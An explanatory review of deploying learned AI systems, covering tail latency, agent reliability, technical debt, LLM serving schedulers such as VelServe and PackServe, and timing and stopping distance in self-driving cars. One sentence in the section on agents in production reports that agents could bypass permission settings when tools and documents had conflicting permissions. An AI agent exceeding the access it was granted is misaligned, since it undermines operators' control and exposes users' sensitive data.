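# Deploying learning-based AI: systems research on timeliness, safety and adversarial robustness

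## What changes when a learned model goes into production

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an output. A model is in production once people or other machines depend on its outputs, as they do with spam filters, translation, chat assistants and, in some cities, driverless cars.

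Researchers mostly judge a model by its score on a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. A classifier that labels 9,600 of 10,000 test photographs correctly has an accuracy of 96%. Accuracy is useful for comparing classifiers, but it is measured under unusually easy conditions. The testers can let the computer run all night and throw out corrupt files. The photographs stay the same from week to week, and in an ordinary test set nobody has chosen them to make the model fail. Each wrong label also lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the label was.

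When a model is in production, its wrong answers, late answers and error messages affect people, so engineers want more than accuracy. They also want the system to respond on time, avoid serious harm in conditions it wasn't trained for, and withstand deliberate attacks. Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) already called for all of these in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*.

### One chat message and one camera frame

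Suppose a user asks a chat service for help with a letter to a landlord. The text travels from the phone to a data centre, where ordinary software checks the account and picks a machine that has the model loaded. The request may wait there, because processors are expensive and operators keep them busy by running many users' requests together. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model typically processes the question in one pass, then makes another pass for each token of the answer. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, so the service shows the words as they come. A second, smaller model may screen the request or the answer for dangerous content. The serving system is all the software and hardware that carry the request to the model and return its answer, including the queue and the filter.

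Many chat services connect the model to software tools so it can search the web, edit a file or send a letter. A model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and using such tools is called an agent, and it can take wrong actions as well as write wrong text.

A self-driving car has to compute its next move on board, without relying on a data centre. Its camera might deliver 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. A neural network marks the vehicles, people and lane lines in each frame. Other software compares them with earlier frames and with radar or laser measurements to work out how fast each thing is moving, and predicts where it will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Some designs merge several of these stages into one large network. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car travels three metres for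 every tenth of a second these steps take. A result that arrives too late is nearly worthless, because people and vehicles have moved and newer frames have come in.

Latency is the delay between an input and its output. For the chat user, it includes the wait for the first word and the pace of the words after it. For the car, the important delay is from when the camera captures an image to when the brakes respond.

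Both systems also face inputs that drift away from the training data. Engineers call this distribution shift. A car trained on dry Californian roads encounters it in its first snowfall. In a chat service, the shift comes from changes in who the users are and what they ask for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its user base is becoming more global. A single input unlike anything in the training data, such as a sofa lying in the fast lane, is called an out-of-distribution input.

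An adversary is a person who chooses inputs or tampers with data to make the system fail. In the chat service, this might be a user looking for wording that gets past the filter. On the road, it might be someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign so that a car fails to recognize it. A low error rate is much less reassuring when there are adversaries, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary requests can occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it.

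### Why averages mislead

An error rate of one in 100,000 would be excellent on almost any hard task. A test set of 10,000 items would show no errors nine times in ten. At a billion requests a day, the same rate produces 10,000 errors a day.

A billion messages a day is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and six messages a week from each would come to about a billion a day. Earlier that year, OpenAI said that the interfaces other companies' software uses to access its models were processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute. Whether 10,000 daily errors matter depends on what they are, which can't be determined from the error rate. Ten thousand wrong drug doses would do much more damage than 10,000 clumsy sentences.

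Average delays hide just as much. If 98 requests take 0.2 seconds each and two take ten seconds, the mean is about 0.4 seconds, which is not how long any of the requests took. Engineers therefore use percentiles. The P99 latency is the delay that 99% of measured events do not exceed, which is ten seconds in this example, and the slowest 1% are part of the "tail". A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for a service, such as returning the first word within a second for 99% of requests. That target may be good enough for a chat service, but in the car, at 30 frames a second, a computer that was late on 1% of frames would be late about once every three seconds.

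An agent can also succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this by running each task five times. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50% accuracy as one that succeeds half of the time on every task, but over many runs the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. A manager could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but choosing tasks this way would not make the second agent reliable.

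Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but their overall measure of reliability rose only a little. Most models still performed well when the experimenters injected tool failures, but many did worse when the instruction was merely reworded. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a paper on stress-testing agents, reports that on τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark, agents with a 60% success rate on a single try could have only 25% consistency over several tries.

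Two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general. The scoring method is still worth copying, particularly the decision to keep safety out of the overall score. An average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Rabanser and colleagues also say that the standard an agent should meet depends on how it is used. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

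### Technical debt in machine-learning systems

Engineers who ran learned models in production had run into the limits of test scores well before there were agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and eight colleagues at Google described the work of keeping such models running. Technical debt is a programmer's metaphor from 1992 for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They argued that learned systems take on all the debt of ordinary software plus a further kind, which lies between the components and is hard to find by reading the code.

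A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input may change the best weights for all the others. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to settings and data selection as well as to inputs. For example, if one team's signal has always read a little too high, another team's model may have learned to allow for that. When the first team corrects the signal without telling anyone, the second team's model gets worse. Something similar can happen when a system combines the votes of several models. The combination works because the models make different mistakes, so a more accurate version of one model can lower the system's accuracy if its remaining mistakes now coincide with the others'.

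Live systems also influence the data they learn from. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, improving the first changes what people click on, which changes what the second learns. A fixed test set doesn't capture this feedback loop. The model may also be a small part of the software. By one rough estimate, a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% code that moves data into and out of it.

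Sculley and colleagues mostly recommended monitoring the running system. Operators can compare the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of labels that later prove correct, since a sudden gap often means the world has changed. They can also limit how many actions of a given type a system may take, such as placing bids or marking messages as spam, raise an alarm when the system reaches that limit, and hold data suppliers to service-level objectives. Where time is short, the researchers favored an automatic response over paging an engineer.

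All of these reports come from one company and include no measurements, and the paper acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric. They therefore don't show how often an upstream correction causes damage downstream. The paper does describe a set of mechanisms, at least one of which has also appeared in systems of a very different design.

### What teams do with agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, is a study of how practitioners build agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots serving real users. They also ran an online survey and based their main results on the 86 of 306 valid responses that described systems in production or pilot use. One interviewed team had a new form of the CACE problem. Its instructions and tests had come to depend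 on how a particular model behaved, and a newer model could break the workflow, so the team kept the old model running alongside the new one.

The survey questions were optional, and the number of answers behind each result varies.

| Survey result for deployed agents | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A response may take minutes or longer | 66% | 53 |
| The team has set no limit on response time | 17% | 53 |
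| Latency is a critical obstacle to deployment | 14.8% | 27 |
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 |
| People check the outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 |

The tolerance for delay is surprising given how much systems research goes into removing it, but the interviews explain most of that tolerance. Many of these agents do background work, such as preparing a request for insurance approval or sorting through a software incident, that would otherwise fall to a busy person who may need hours. Five minutes is fast by comparison, and some teams collect requests and run them overnight. Only five of the 20 cases needed responses in real time. These included the voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, and their builders found latency the hardest problem of all. Speed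 matters enormously in some products and hardly at all in others, so an average over both kinds is not very useful.

More teams struggled with reliability than with any other problem, and they usually responded by restricting what the agent could do. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Six gave the agent read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults and proposes repairs, which a human engineer carries out. Three teams ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment. In one of these, an agent that migrates code could merge its changes only after software had verified them. Another team wrote its own layer of simplified commands between the agent and the production tools. One gave the agent its user's access rights, but reported that this remained difficult because agents could bypass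 the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they put correctness first and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to prevent harm, so security was largely a by-product. The survey also found that 69% of the systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data, which makes those restrictions less reassuring. An agent with read-only access can still pass that data on if it has any way to send text out.

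Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed systems omits projects that failed before deployment, so it cannot show whether restrictions separate the successes from the failures; the failed agents may have had restrictions too. Nobody audited the systems or counted their errors. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The answers date from April to November 2025, and the models have changed a good deal since. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study supports, at most, the conclusion that in 2025 many teams got agents working by limiting what the agents could do, and believed that the limits helped.

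Published accounts of single systems provide no stronger evidence on this point. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, covered four agent systems that help run cloud services and are reportedly used in production. Each report came from the operator that had built the agent, and nobody had independently replicated the results.

### Why timeliness, safety and robustness belong together

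Timeliness, safety and adversarial robustness all depend on the rest of the system as well as the model. A chat user's wait depends partly on the queue, the filter and the length of other people's requests. Whether a misread camera frame hurts anyone depends on the other sensors, the planner and the brakes. What an attacker can achieve depends on which tools and data the agent can reach. The three problems are hard to divide among separate teams because they involve the same components, so a change made to address one affects the others.

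Some of those effects are harmful. A second model that screens every answer may catch dangerous ones, but it adds delay, and an operator under load will be tempted to skip the check. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues cut its response times by orders of magnitude by storing ready-made actions. When a request comes in, the system looks for a similar earlier one and reuses the action prepared for it. However, a request that resembles an earlier one but differs in an important detail can trigger the wrong action, and an adversary who learns how the matching works can try to exploit it. Similarly, a rule that the car should stop whenever its camera shows something unfamiliar protects passengers from gaps in the training data, but it also lets anyone with a strange enough object stop the car in traffic.

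## Keeping response times short on shared servers

Chat users share the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and this sharing causes much of their delay. A program called the scheduler decides which requests a GPU works on in the next few milliseconds, and most research on response times is about how the scheduler should decide.

### What happens to a request

Once a request leaves the queue, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. This phase is called prefill. The model then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, in a phase called decode.

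Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but decode leaves them mostly idle because the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic for a single token. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Mistral-7B, a small model, on an Nvidia A100. The main calculations took about as long for one decode token as for 128 prompt tokens. Batching reduces this waste by fetching the weights once and using them for the next token of many answers. In the paper's measurements, decode throughput grew almost in proportion to batch size, while prefill throughput hardly grew because prefill already filled the GPU.

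To choose the next token, the model compares the latest token with all the earlier ones, using two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. These don't change once the model has computed them, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Datta, Khare and colleagues (2026) report in *VelServe* that the cache for the model Qwen3-8B needs about 144 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token document would fill about 14 of the 94 gigabytes on the GPU they used. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses a compressed form of attention, needs about 10 kilobytes per token. A server can keep the cache after an answer ends and reuse it for the next request that begins with the same text, but a cache shared between users can leak information about their prompts.

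The time to first token (TTFT) is the time from a request's arrival to the first token of its answer, including queueing and prefill. The time between tokens (TBT) is the gap between consecutive tokens. All the answers in a batch get their next token when the pass ends, so one slow pass delays them all.

### From Clipper to DistServe

Early serving systems ran models that give one short answer per request, such as a label for a photograph. Processing these requests one at a time wastes hardware capacity, but collecting a large batch makes the earliest requests wait. *Clipper* (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016) enlarged batches only as far as a latency target allowed. It also cached answers to frequent queries and, when an application combined several models, could reply without waiting for the slowest one. On four benchmark datasets, it kept delays under 20 milliseconds.

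Text generation requests in the same batch may finish at very different times, because one answer may need ten tokens and another a thousand. In serving programs that batched whole requests, new requests could not start until the longest answer was complete. Orca, a system from 2022, removed that wait. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it updates the batch after every pass through the model, replacing finished requests with new ones. But processing a new prompt could hold up the whole batch, delaying answers already under way. Agrawal and colleagues recorded pauses of several seconds in the middle of answers in vLLM, a widely used serving program with the same policy.

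Sarathi-Serve cuts long prompts into chunks. Each pass processes one token for every running answer and uses the rest of a fixed token budget for part of a waiting prompt. With Mistral-7B on one A100, it sustained 2.6 times vLLM's load under the same limits on tail delay. The budget limits how many tokens a pass processes, but the time a pass takes can still vary. A short prompt that arrives behind a long one also has to wait for all of the long one's chunks.

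In *DistServe*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) put prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so that reading one person's prompt no longer slows another person's answer. They report up to 7.4 times lower cost per query while meeting the latency objectives. But each request must still move from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs, and this transfer caused its own delays. When Datta and colleagues tested a similar split system, a pass that admitted new requests took 170 to 185 milliseconds, regardless of how many it admitted, while a typical answer averaged about 34 milliseconds per token.

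### VelServe

By 2026 the remaining problem was a small share of slow passes, which matters because a long answer takes many passes. If 1% of passes run late, independently of one another, about 95% of 300-token answers (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) include at least one late pass. In practice, late passes often come in bursts, for example when the ordinary computer that feeds the GPU stalls, so some answers have no late passes while others have several close together.

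Datta and colleagues designed VelServe, an add-on scheduler for vLLM, to make late passes much rarer. It predicts the duration of each pass with this formula:

`t = a + c_p·p + c_d·b + g·Σ(C_i·k_i) + ε`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t` | Duration of the pass |
| `a` | Fixed time that every pass takes |
| `p`, `c_p` | Number of prompt tokens in the pass, and the time each one adds |
| `b`, `c_d` | Number of answers receiving a token, and the time each one adds |
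| `C_i`, `k_i` | Length of prompt chunk *i*, and the number of tokens before it in the same prompt |
| `g` | Extra time for looking back at earlier tokens, added up over all chunks |
| `ε` | The part of the duration that the other terms fail to predict, including stalls |

With older forms of attention, a chunk near the end of a long prompt takes far longer to process than a chunk with the same number of tokens near the beginning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses compressed attention, for which `g` is close to zero and the token count predicts processing time well.

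Other schedulers also predict how long a pass will take. One of them, Medha, adds prompt tokens until the prediction reaches the limit, which leaves no room for error. In the authors' reconstruction of Medha, 1.4% to 4% of passes ran past 150 milliseconds, although the scheduler had planned none of them to. VelServe holds back a margin, `Q`:

`N* = max{N : t̂(N) + Q ≤ S_D − δ}`

The token budget `N*` is the largest number of tokens `N` whose predicted time `t̂(N)`, plus the margin, fits within the target. The target `S_D` is 150 milliseconds in most of the tests, and `δ` is a small allowance for delivering the token. To set the margin, Datta and colleagues first work out how often a pass may overrun:

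`η = β(1 − α)(k + 1)/ō`

Here `η` is the permitted share of late passes and `α` is the share of requests that should succeed, 0.99. Half of the permitted failures are for late tokens after the first (`β` = 0.5), and the other half are for late first tokens. `k` is the number of late gaps allowed in one answer, which was zero in the single-GPU tests, and `ō` is the average answer length. For 300-token answers, `η` is 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 300, or one pass in 60,000. An answer then has 0.005 late passes on average, so at most 0.5% of answers can have any. This bound holds even when delays come in bursts.

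VelServe then sets `Q` from the largest prediction errors in its last 200,000 passes. Only three or four of those errors may exceed a one-in-60,000 margin, so a few rare events determine its size. The margin therefore responds slowly to a new kind of stall, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. The errors also have to be measured on the live load. On Qwen3-8B at one request per second, only 47.6% of requests met their targets with a margin of 9.4 milliseconds that was measured in advance and then frozen. With continuous measurement, the margin settled near 48 milliseconds and 99.6% of requests met their targets.

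Reserving time slows prefill, the reading of prompts, and can make first tokens late. To compensate, VelServe first serves the prompt with the fewest tokens left to read. Each request's deadline for its first token is one second or three times the time its prefill would take on an idle machine, whichever is longer. A prompt that needs 20 seconds of prefill therefore has a minute, so letting a short prompt go first delays it only a little, while a short prompt waiting behind it would miss its one-second deadline. VelServe puts requests that could no longer meet their deadlines even on an idle machine behind the others, but still answers them. According to the paper's analysis, long prompts can meet their deadlines under this order as long as shorter ones take up less than about two thirds of the prefill capacity.

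When Datta and colleagues added only the budget or only the ordering to vLLM, fewer than two thirds of requests met their targets at any load they tried. When they added both, more than 90% did.

The main test mixed many prompts of up to 2,000 tokens with a few of 64,000 to 120,000, and ran each model on one H100 GPU. The table compares VelServe with Medha, the best of the five other schedulers tested. It gives the highest number of requests per second at which each scheduler met the targets for at least 90% of requests.

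| Model | Gaps that must be within 150 ms | Medha | VelServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% of each answer's gaps | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Every gap | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 99% of each answer's gaps | 0.67 | at least 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Every gap | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% of each answer's gaps | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Every gap | 0.44 | 1.29 |

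The every-gap figures for VelServe are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 1.08 for Qwen3-8B and 1.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite under what seem to be the same conditions. VelServe leads with either set of figures, but the size of its lead under the stricter rule is unclear.

Most of the measurements lasted two minutes at each load, with synthetic arrivals or a replayed record of real requests. A 100-minute run gave a similar result, with 95% of requests meeting their targets. None of the tests involved live users. Datta and colleagues wrote their own versions of several competitors, which could have biased the comparison, although two of these versions did better than the original code.

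VelServe handled the longest prompts badly under heavy load. In a 40-minute run on Qwen3-8B, 19% of prompts over 64,000 tokens timed out after five minutes without a first token. In a real service, users who retry after such timeouts add to the load, which can lead to an outage. Plain vLLM had no timeouts in the same run, but half of all its users waited more than 33 seconds for a first token, against 0.3 seconds with VelServe.

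### How the metric changes the verdict

Researchers have summarized the gaps between tokens in at least three ways. Zhong and colleagues set a limit on each answer's mean time per token. Agrawal and colleagues pooled the gaps from all answers and took the P99, the length that only the longest 1% of gaps exceed. Datta and colleagues calculated a P99 for each answer.

The researchers compared VelServe with vLLM by replaying 1,200 recorded requests over 20 minutes on a system with four GPUs for prefill and four for decode.

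| Measure | vLLM | VelServe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per token, P99 across answers | 60.9 ms | 40.5 ms |
| Share of all gaps longer than 150 ms | 3.25% | 1.57% |
| Answers whose own P99 gap is within 150 ms | 19.6% | 45.3% |
| Answers that also get their first token on time | 15.6% | 35.1% |

Both systems' mean gaps are well within 150 milliseconds, but both systems fail on pooled P99 because more than 1% of all gaps are too long. Only the P99 for each answer shows how many users each system failed. By that measure, VelServe does much better but still fails more than half of its users. It made new requests wait and admitted them in groups, so each answer went through fewer slow passes, but it could not make those passes shorter.

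A pooled P99 can also make a system look better than it is. In the earlier example, where exactly 1% of passes run late, the pooled figure would just meet its target. A 300-token answer meets its own P99 target if it has no more than three late gaps. Answers of that length would average three, but the number would vary by chance, and about 35% of them would have four or more and miss the target.

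The strictest metric doesn't suit every service. Tokens that arrive every 150 milliseconds come faster than most adults read, and someone with a few unread words on the screen may not notice a pause, but a speech synthesizer falls silent when it runs out of text. Datta and colleagues also scored their runs by a looser rule, which required only that an answer start and finish on time. VelServe remained ahead, but its smallest lead, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with prompt lengths taken from the recorded requests, was 1.1 to 1. Much of its advantage therefore depends on whether pauses mid-answer matter to users.

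Delays can also look shorter when a service drops slow requests. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, warn that a low P95 delay with a low completion rate is a sign that the service has dropped work. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every timeout as a failure.

### Long answers and tasks with many steps

A server can measure a prompt's length on arrival, but it can only estimate the length of the answer. In *Beyond Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 20 times and found that for some, the standard deviation of answer length was nearly half the mean. Several schedulers predict the length anyway and give priority to requests with short predicted answers. This lowers the average delay when the predictions are accurate, but a request with a long answer can wait a very long time if shorter ones keep arriving.

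Their scheduler, UniBoost, published in June 2026, does without predictions. It starts from first come, first served and gives each request a head start, which the paper calls a boost. Requests run in order of arrival time minus boost, and the boost is:

`b(w) = (1/γ)·ln(1/(1 − e^(−γw)))`

The variable `w` is the amount of work the server has already done on the request, or the work needed to read its prompt if that is larger. The setting `γ`, which UniBoost adjusts based on recent delays, controls how strongly it prioritizes new and short requests. With `γ` at 0.1 per second, for example, a request with one second of work gets a boost of 23.5 seconds, and one with 30 seconds of work gets half a second. A short request that arrives ten seconds after a long one will overtake it, but one that arrives 25 seconds after it will not, so short requests can't keep overtaking a long one forever.

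Switching between answers also adds work, because the server may have to move or recompute a large key-value cache. UniBoost therefore lets a running answer keep its place until it reaches the next in a series of doubling thresholds, such as 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

Li and colleagues compared UniBoost with a shortest-remaining-first scheduler given the true answer lengths. On a mix of 70% reasoning tasks and 30% recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, UniBoost cut the P99 time to complete an answer by 35%, but the mean completion time was 19% longer and the mean gap between tokens 25% longer. An operator who has guaranteed a maximum delay might accept that, but the service would have become slower for most users in this test. The result also depends on the workload, because they found that no single ordering rule is best for every mix of answer lengths and arrival patterns.

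For an agent, even the time to complete one answer is the wrong thing to measure. The agent may call the model many times, and its user is waiting for the whole task. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAGENT*, published in May 2026, accordingly give each workflow a single deadline. The scheduler can't see every step in advance, because later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. It estimates how long the calls known so far would take on an otherwise empty cluster, and revises that figure, `H`, as new calls appear. Each waiting call then gets a risk score:

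`R = (time since the workflow arrived + projected time to finish this call)/H`

The call with the highest score goes first. Suppose two workflows arrived 12 seconds ago, and each has a call that would take 3 more seconds. If the first workflow should take 10 seconds in all and the second 60, their scores are 1.5 and 0.25, so the first workflow's call gets priority. HexAGenT also chooses which GPUs handle the prefill and decode of each call, which matters in a cluster that mixes older and newer hardware.

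Peng and colleagues report the shortest deadline that 99% of workflows can meet, as a multiple of the time each would take alone. On a mixed set of tasks with the model Qwen3-235B, the multiple fell from 8.96 with the best competing scheduler to 3.94 with theirs, a reduction of 56%. A task that takes ten seconds on an empty cluster would therefore need a deadline of about 39 seconds instead of 90. The average improvement on mixed hardware was much smaller, 24.5% at the 99% level and 13.0% at the 95% level. The paper's abstract gives higher averages, 33.0% and 20.1%.

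These experiments replayed prepared sets of 100 to 400 workflows. With only 100, the second-slowest workflow determines the 99% figure, so one lucky placement could change it noticeably. Most operators may find a simpler method more useful, which is to serve calls in the order their workflows arrived rather than the order the calls arrived. This reduced the stretch at the 95% level by 31.4% on average, and it requires no predictions, only a label showing which calls belong together.

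### What short delays cost in capacity

When a scheduler holds time in reserve, the GPU has less time for processing prompts. VelServe's margin on Qwen3-8B took up almost a third of its 150-millisecond limit. At moderate load, its typical gap between tokens was also longer than vLLM's, because each smaller pass does less work. In the test with separate prefill and decode GPUs, the median wait for a first token rose from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds.

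The choice of target affects how much hardware a service needs. If capacity adds up across GPUs, the results of Datta and colleagues imply that a service handling ten Qwen3-8B requests per second would need 16 GPUs with Medha or seven with VelServe to keep 99% of each answer's gaps within 150 milliseconds. To keep every gap within that limit, it would need 56 with Medha or between seven and ten with VelServe, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

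*PackServe* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) lets responses slow down, within limits, to use fewer machines. The paper describes agent requests on the servers of the Chinese company Ant Group, which contained about 192 times as many input tokens as output tokens. The key-value cache already held 78% of the input, mostly the history of earlier steps. The servers also had plenty of spare capacity. In a day-long record, the median load was 0.76 running requests per serving instance (one copy of the model and the GPUs it runs on).

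Packing more requests onto each instance has a limit, which Tan and colleagues estimate as follows:

`time per token ≈ T_iter(b)/(1 − λ·T_pre)`

`T_iter(b)` is the duration of a decode pass with `b` answers in the batch, `λ` is the request arrival rate, and `T_pre` is the time to process each request's prompt (prefill). The product `λ·T_pre` is the fraction of time an instance spends processing prompts. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds and prompts occupy a third of the time, users get a token every 30 milliseconds on average. Sending a request to an instance that hasn't cached the request's history increases `T_pre` and slows responses for everyone using that instance.

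PackServe therefore rules out instances that would have to recompute too much of the prompt, and then those where it predicts that the time per token would exceed the target. From the rest, it picks the one with the most answers in progress, so that other instances can empty. In a test on a single instance, raising the target from 30 to 50 milliseconds roughly doubled the batch size but increased total output by only 14.4%, because the additional requests brought more prompts to process.

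Tan and colleagues tested a prototype on 64 GPUs with an hour of traffic derived from production records. The prototype used 13.0% to 24.6% fewer GPU-hours than two other recent schedulers. It met its targets for the median time per token in each minute, but the slowest answers could be much slower than those targets.

Of the four schedulers from 2026, PackServe is the only one with published results from live traffic. Ant Group added PackServe's scheduling policy to an existing system of more than 1,000 GPUs that serves a model with about 700 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues compared six days under the old policy with the same six weekdays under PackServe, one week apart. PackServe used 34.7% fewer serving instances, and each instance handled 36.8% more requests. The mean time to first token rose by 66.4%, which Ant Group considered acceptable.

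The live comparison is better evidence than a replay that the policy works in practice, but weaker evidence of how much it saves. A replay can give both schedulers the same requests, whereas here they ran in different weeks. Multiplying the live figures suggests that total traffic was about a tenth lighter under PackServe, although multiplying averages may not give an accurate total. Lighter traffic would explain part of the saving.

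The live results also contain no tail figures for the gaps between tokens. The median time per token peaked at 79.8% of its target, which is reassuring about the typical request. But vLLM's mean times looked just as comfortable in the test by Datta and colleagues, where four in five answers missed their own P99 target. The median can't show whether Ant Group's users had a similar experience or a much better one.

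## Meeting deadlines in cars and robots

In a car or a robot, the surroundings change while the computer works, so a late answer can be wrong even if the model made no mistake.

### The loop from sensing to acting

A self-driving car goes from camera frame to braking in four steps, which engineers call perception, prediction, planning and control. The steps form a loop, because each movement of the car changes what its sensors record next. Robots run a similar loop, with motors in place of brakes and steering.

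Suppose a cyclist is crossing the road at 5 metres per second and the detector takes 200 milliseconds to process a frame. By the time the planner receives the cyclist's position, the cyclist has moved another metre. The detection would count as correct on a test set because the bounding box matches the image, but a planner that treated it as the current position might steer into a gap that has closed. Prediction software can correct for the delay if the cyclist keeps moving at the same speed, but not if the cyclist suddenly brakes.

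The delays of successive stages add up. Engineers can run the stages in parallel, so that the detector works on a new frame while the planner handles the previous one. The car then processes more frames per second, but it still takes just as long to brake in response to any one frame.

### Hard and soft deadlines

A deadline is hard if a late result counts as a failure, however good it is. An airbag has a hard deadline because it must inflate before the driver's head reaches the steering wheel. A deadline is soft if a late result loses only some of its value, as a late chat answer does. Perception in a car is more difficult to classify. One late frame usually does little harm, since another follows 33 milliseconds later, but several in a row can cause a crash.

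Engineers traditionally guarantee hard deadlines by estimating the longest time each task could take, then drawing up a schedule that works even if every task takes that long. Modern hardware makes this difficult. As *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* explains, caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies make execution times vary widely, often with a long tail.

The time that learned perception takes also depends on the scene. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from Baidu's Apollo self-driving cars and found that the 99th-percentile response time of perception was 3.3 times the mean. The traffic-light detector, for example, took longer when there were more lights to examine. An attacker can exploit this by adding things that take time to process. A schedule that allows for the worst case leaves the processor idle most of the time, when it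 could be running a more accurate model.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is:

`d = vτ + v²/(2a)`

Here `d` is the stopping distance in metres, `v` is the speed in metres per second, `τ` is the delay in seconds between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and `a` is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

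A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop under firm braking of 6 m/s². A delay of 100 milliseconds before braking adds 3 metres, for a total of 78, and a delay of 500 milliseconds adds 15, for a total of 90. If an obstacle is 78 metres away, the car with the shorter delay just stops in time, while the car with the longer delay hits it at 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres an hour.

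A shorter delay doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle. Gog and colleagues compared two detectors from the same family on a real car, using a replica of a pedestrian.

| | Fast detector | Accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it detects the pedestrian | 40 m | 72 m |
| Stopping distance at 7 m/s | 7.7 m | 11.1 m |
| Stopping distance at 17 m/s | 43.4 m | about 52 m |

The last figure for the accurate detector is calculated from the others, which imply a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s² and delays of about 0.07 and 0.57 seconds.

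If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car going 7 metres per second, the car can stop in time only with the fast detector. (The paper puts the pedestrian 12 metres away, but by its own figures the car could stop in time with either detector at that distance.) At 17 metres per second on an open road, the fast detector detects the pedestrian 3 metres too late, while the accurate one leaves 20 metres to spare. The fast detector is therefore safer when something appears suddenly at close range, and the accurate one when the car is moving fast and the obstacle is visible from far away. By the same arithmetic, a car can stop within its detection range at speeds up to about 16 metres per second with the fast detector and about 20 with the accurate one.

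### Scoring a detector against the present

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) tests a detector's output against the current state of the world, whereas ordinary tests compare it with the frame the detector processed, however long that took. The benchmark plays a video at normal speed. Each time a new frame arrives, it scores the detector's most recent output against the objects in that frame, even if the output describes a much older one. A slow detector therefore gets a low score without a separate penalty for delay.

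The experiments used driving videos from two American cities, recorded at 30 frames a second, and tested the detectors on 24 clips. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, draws more accurate boxes around them and produces fewer false alarms.

| Detector and method | Time per frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
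| Most accurate detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming test | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium-speed detector, streaming test | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, waiting for fresh frames | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting added | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| A slower setting of that detector, with forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fast detector kept up with the camera, as many engineers thought a real-time detector should, by processing images shrunk to a fifth of their width and height. It missed nearly all small and medium-sized objects, but for objects that looked large in the image, it scored 18.1, compared with 9.3 for the slow detector.

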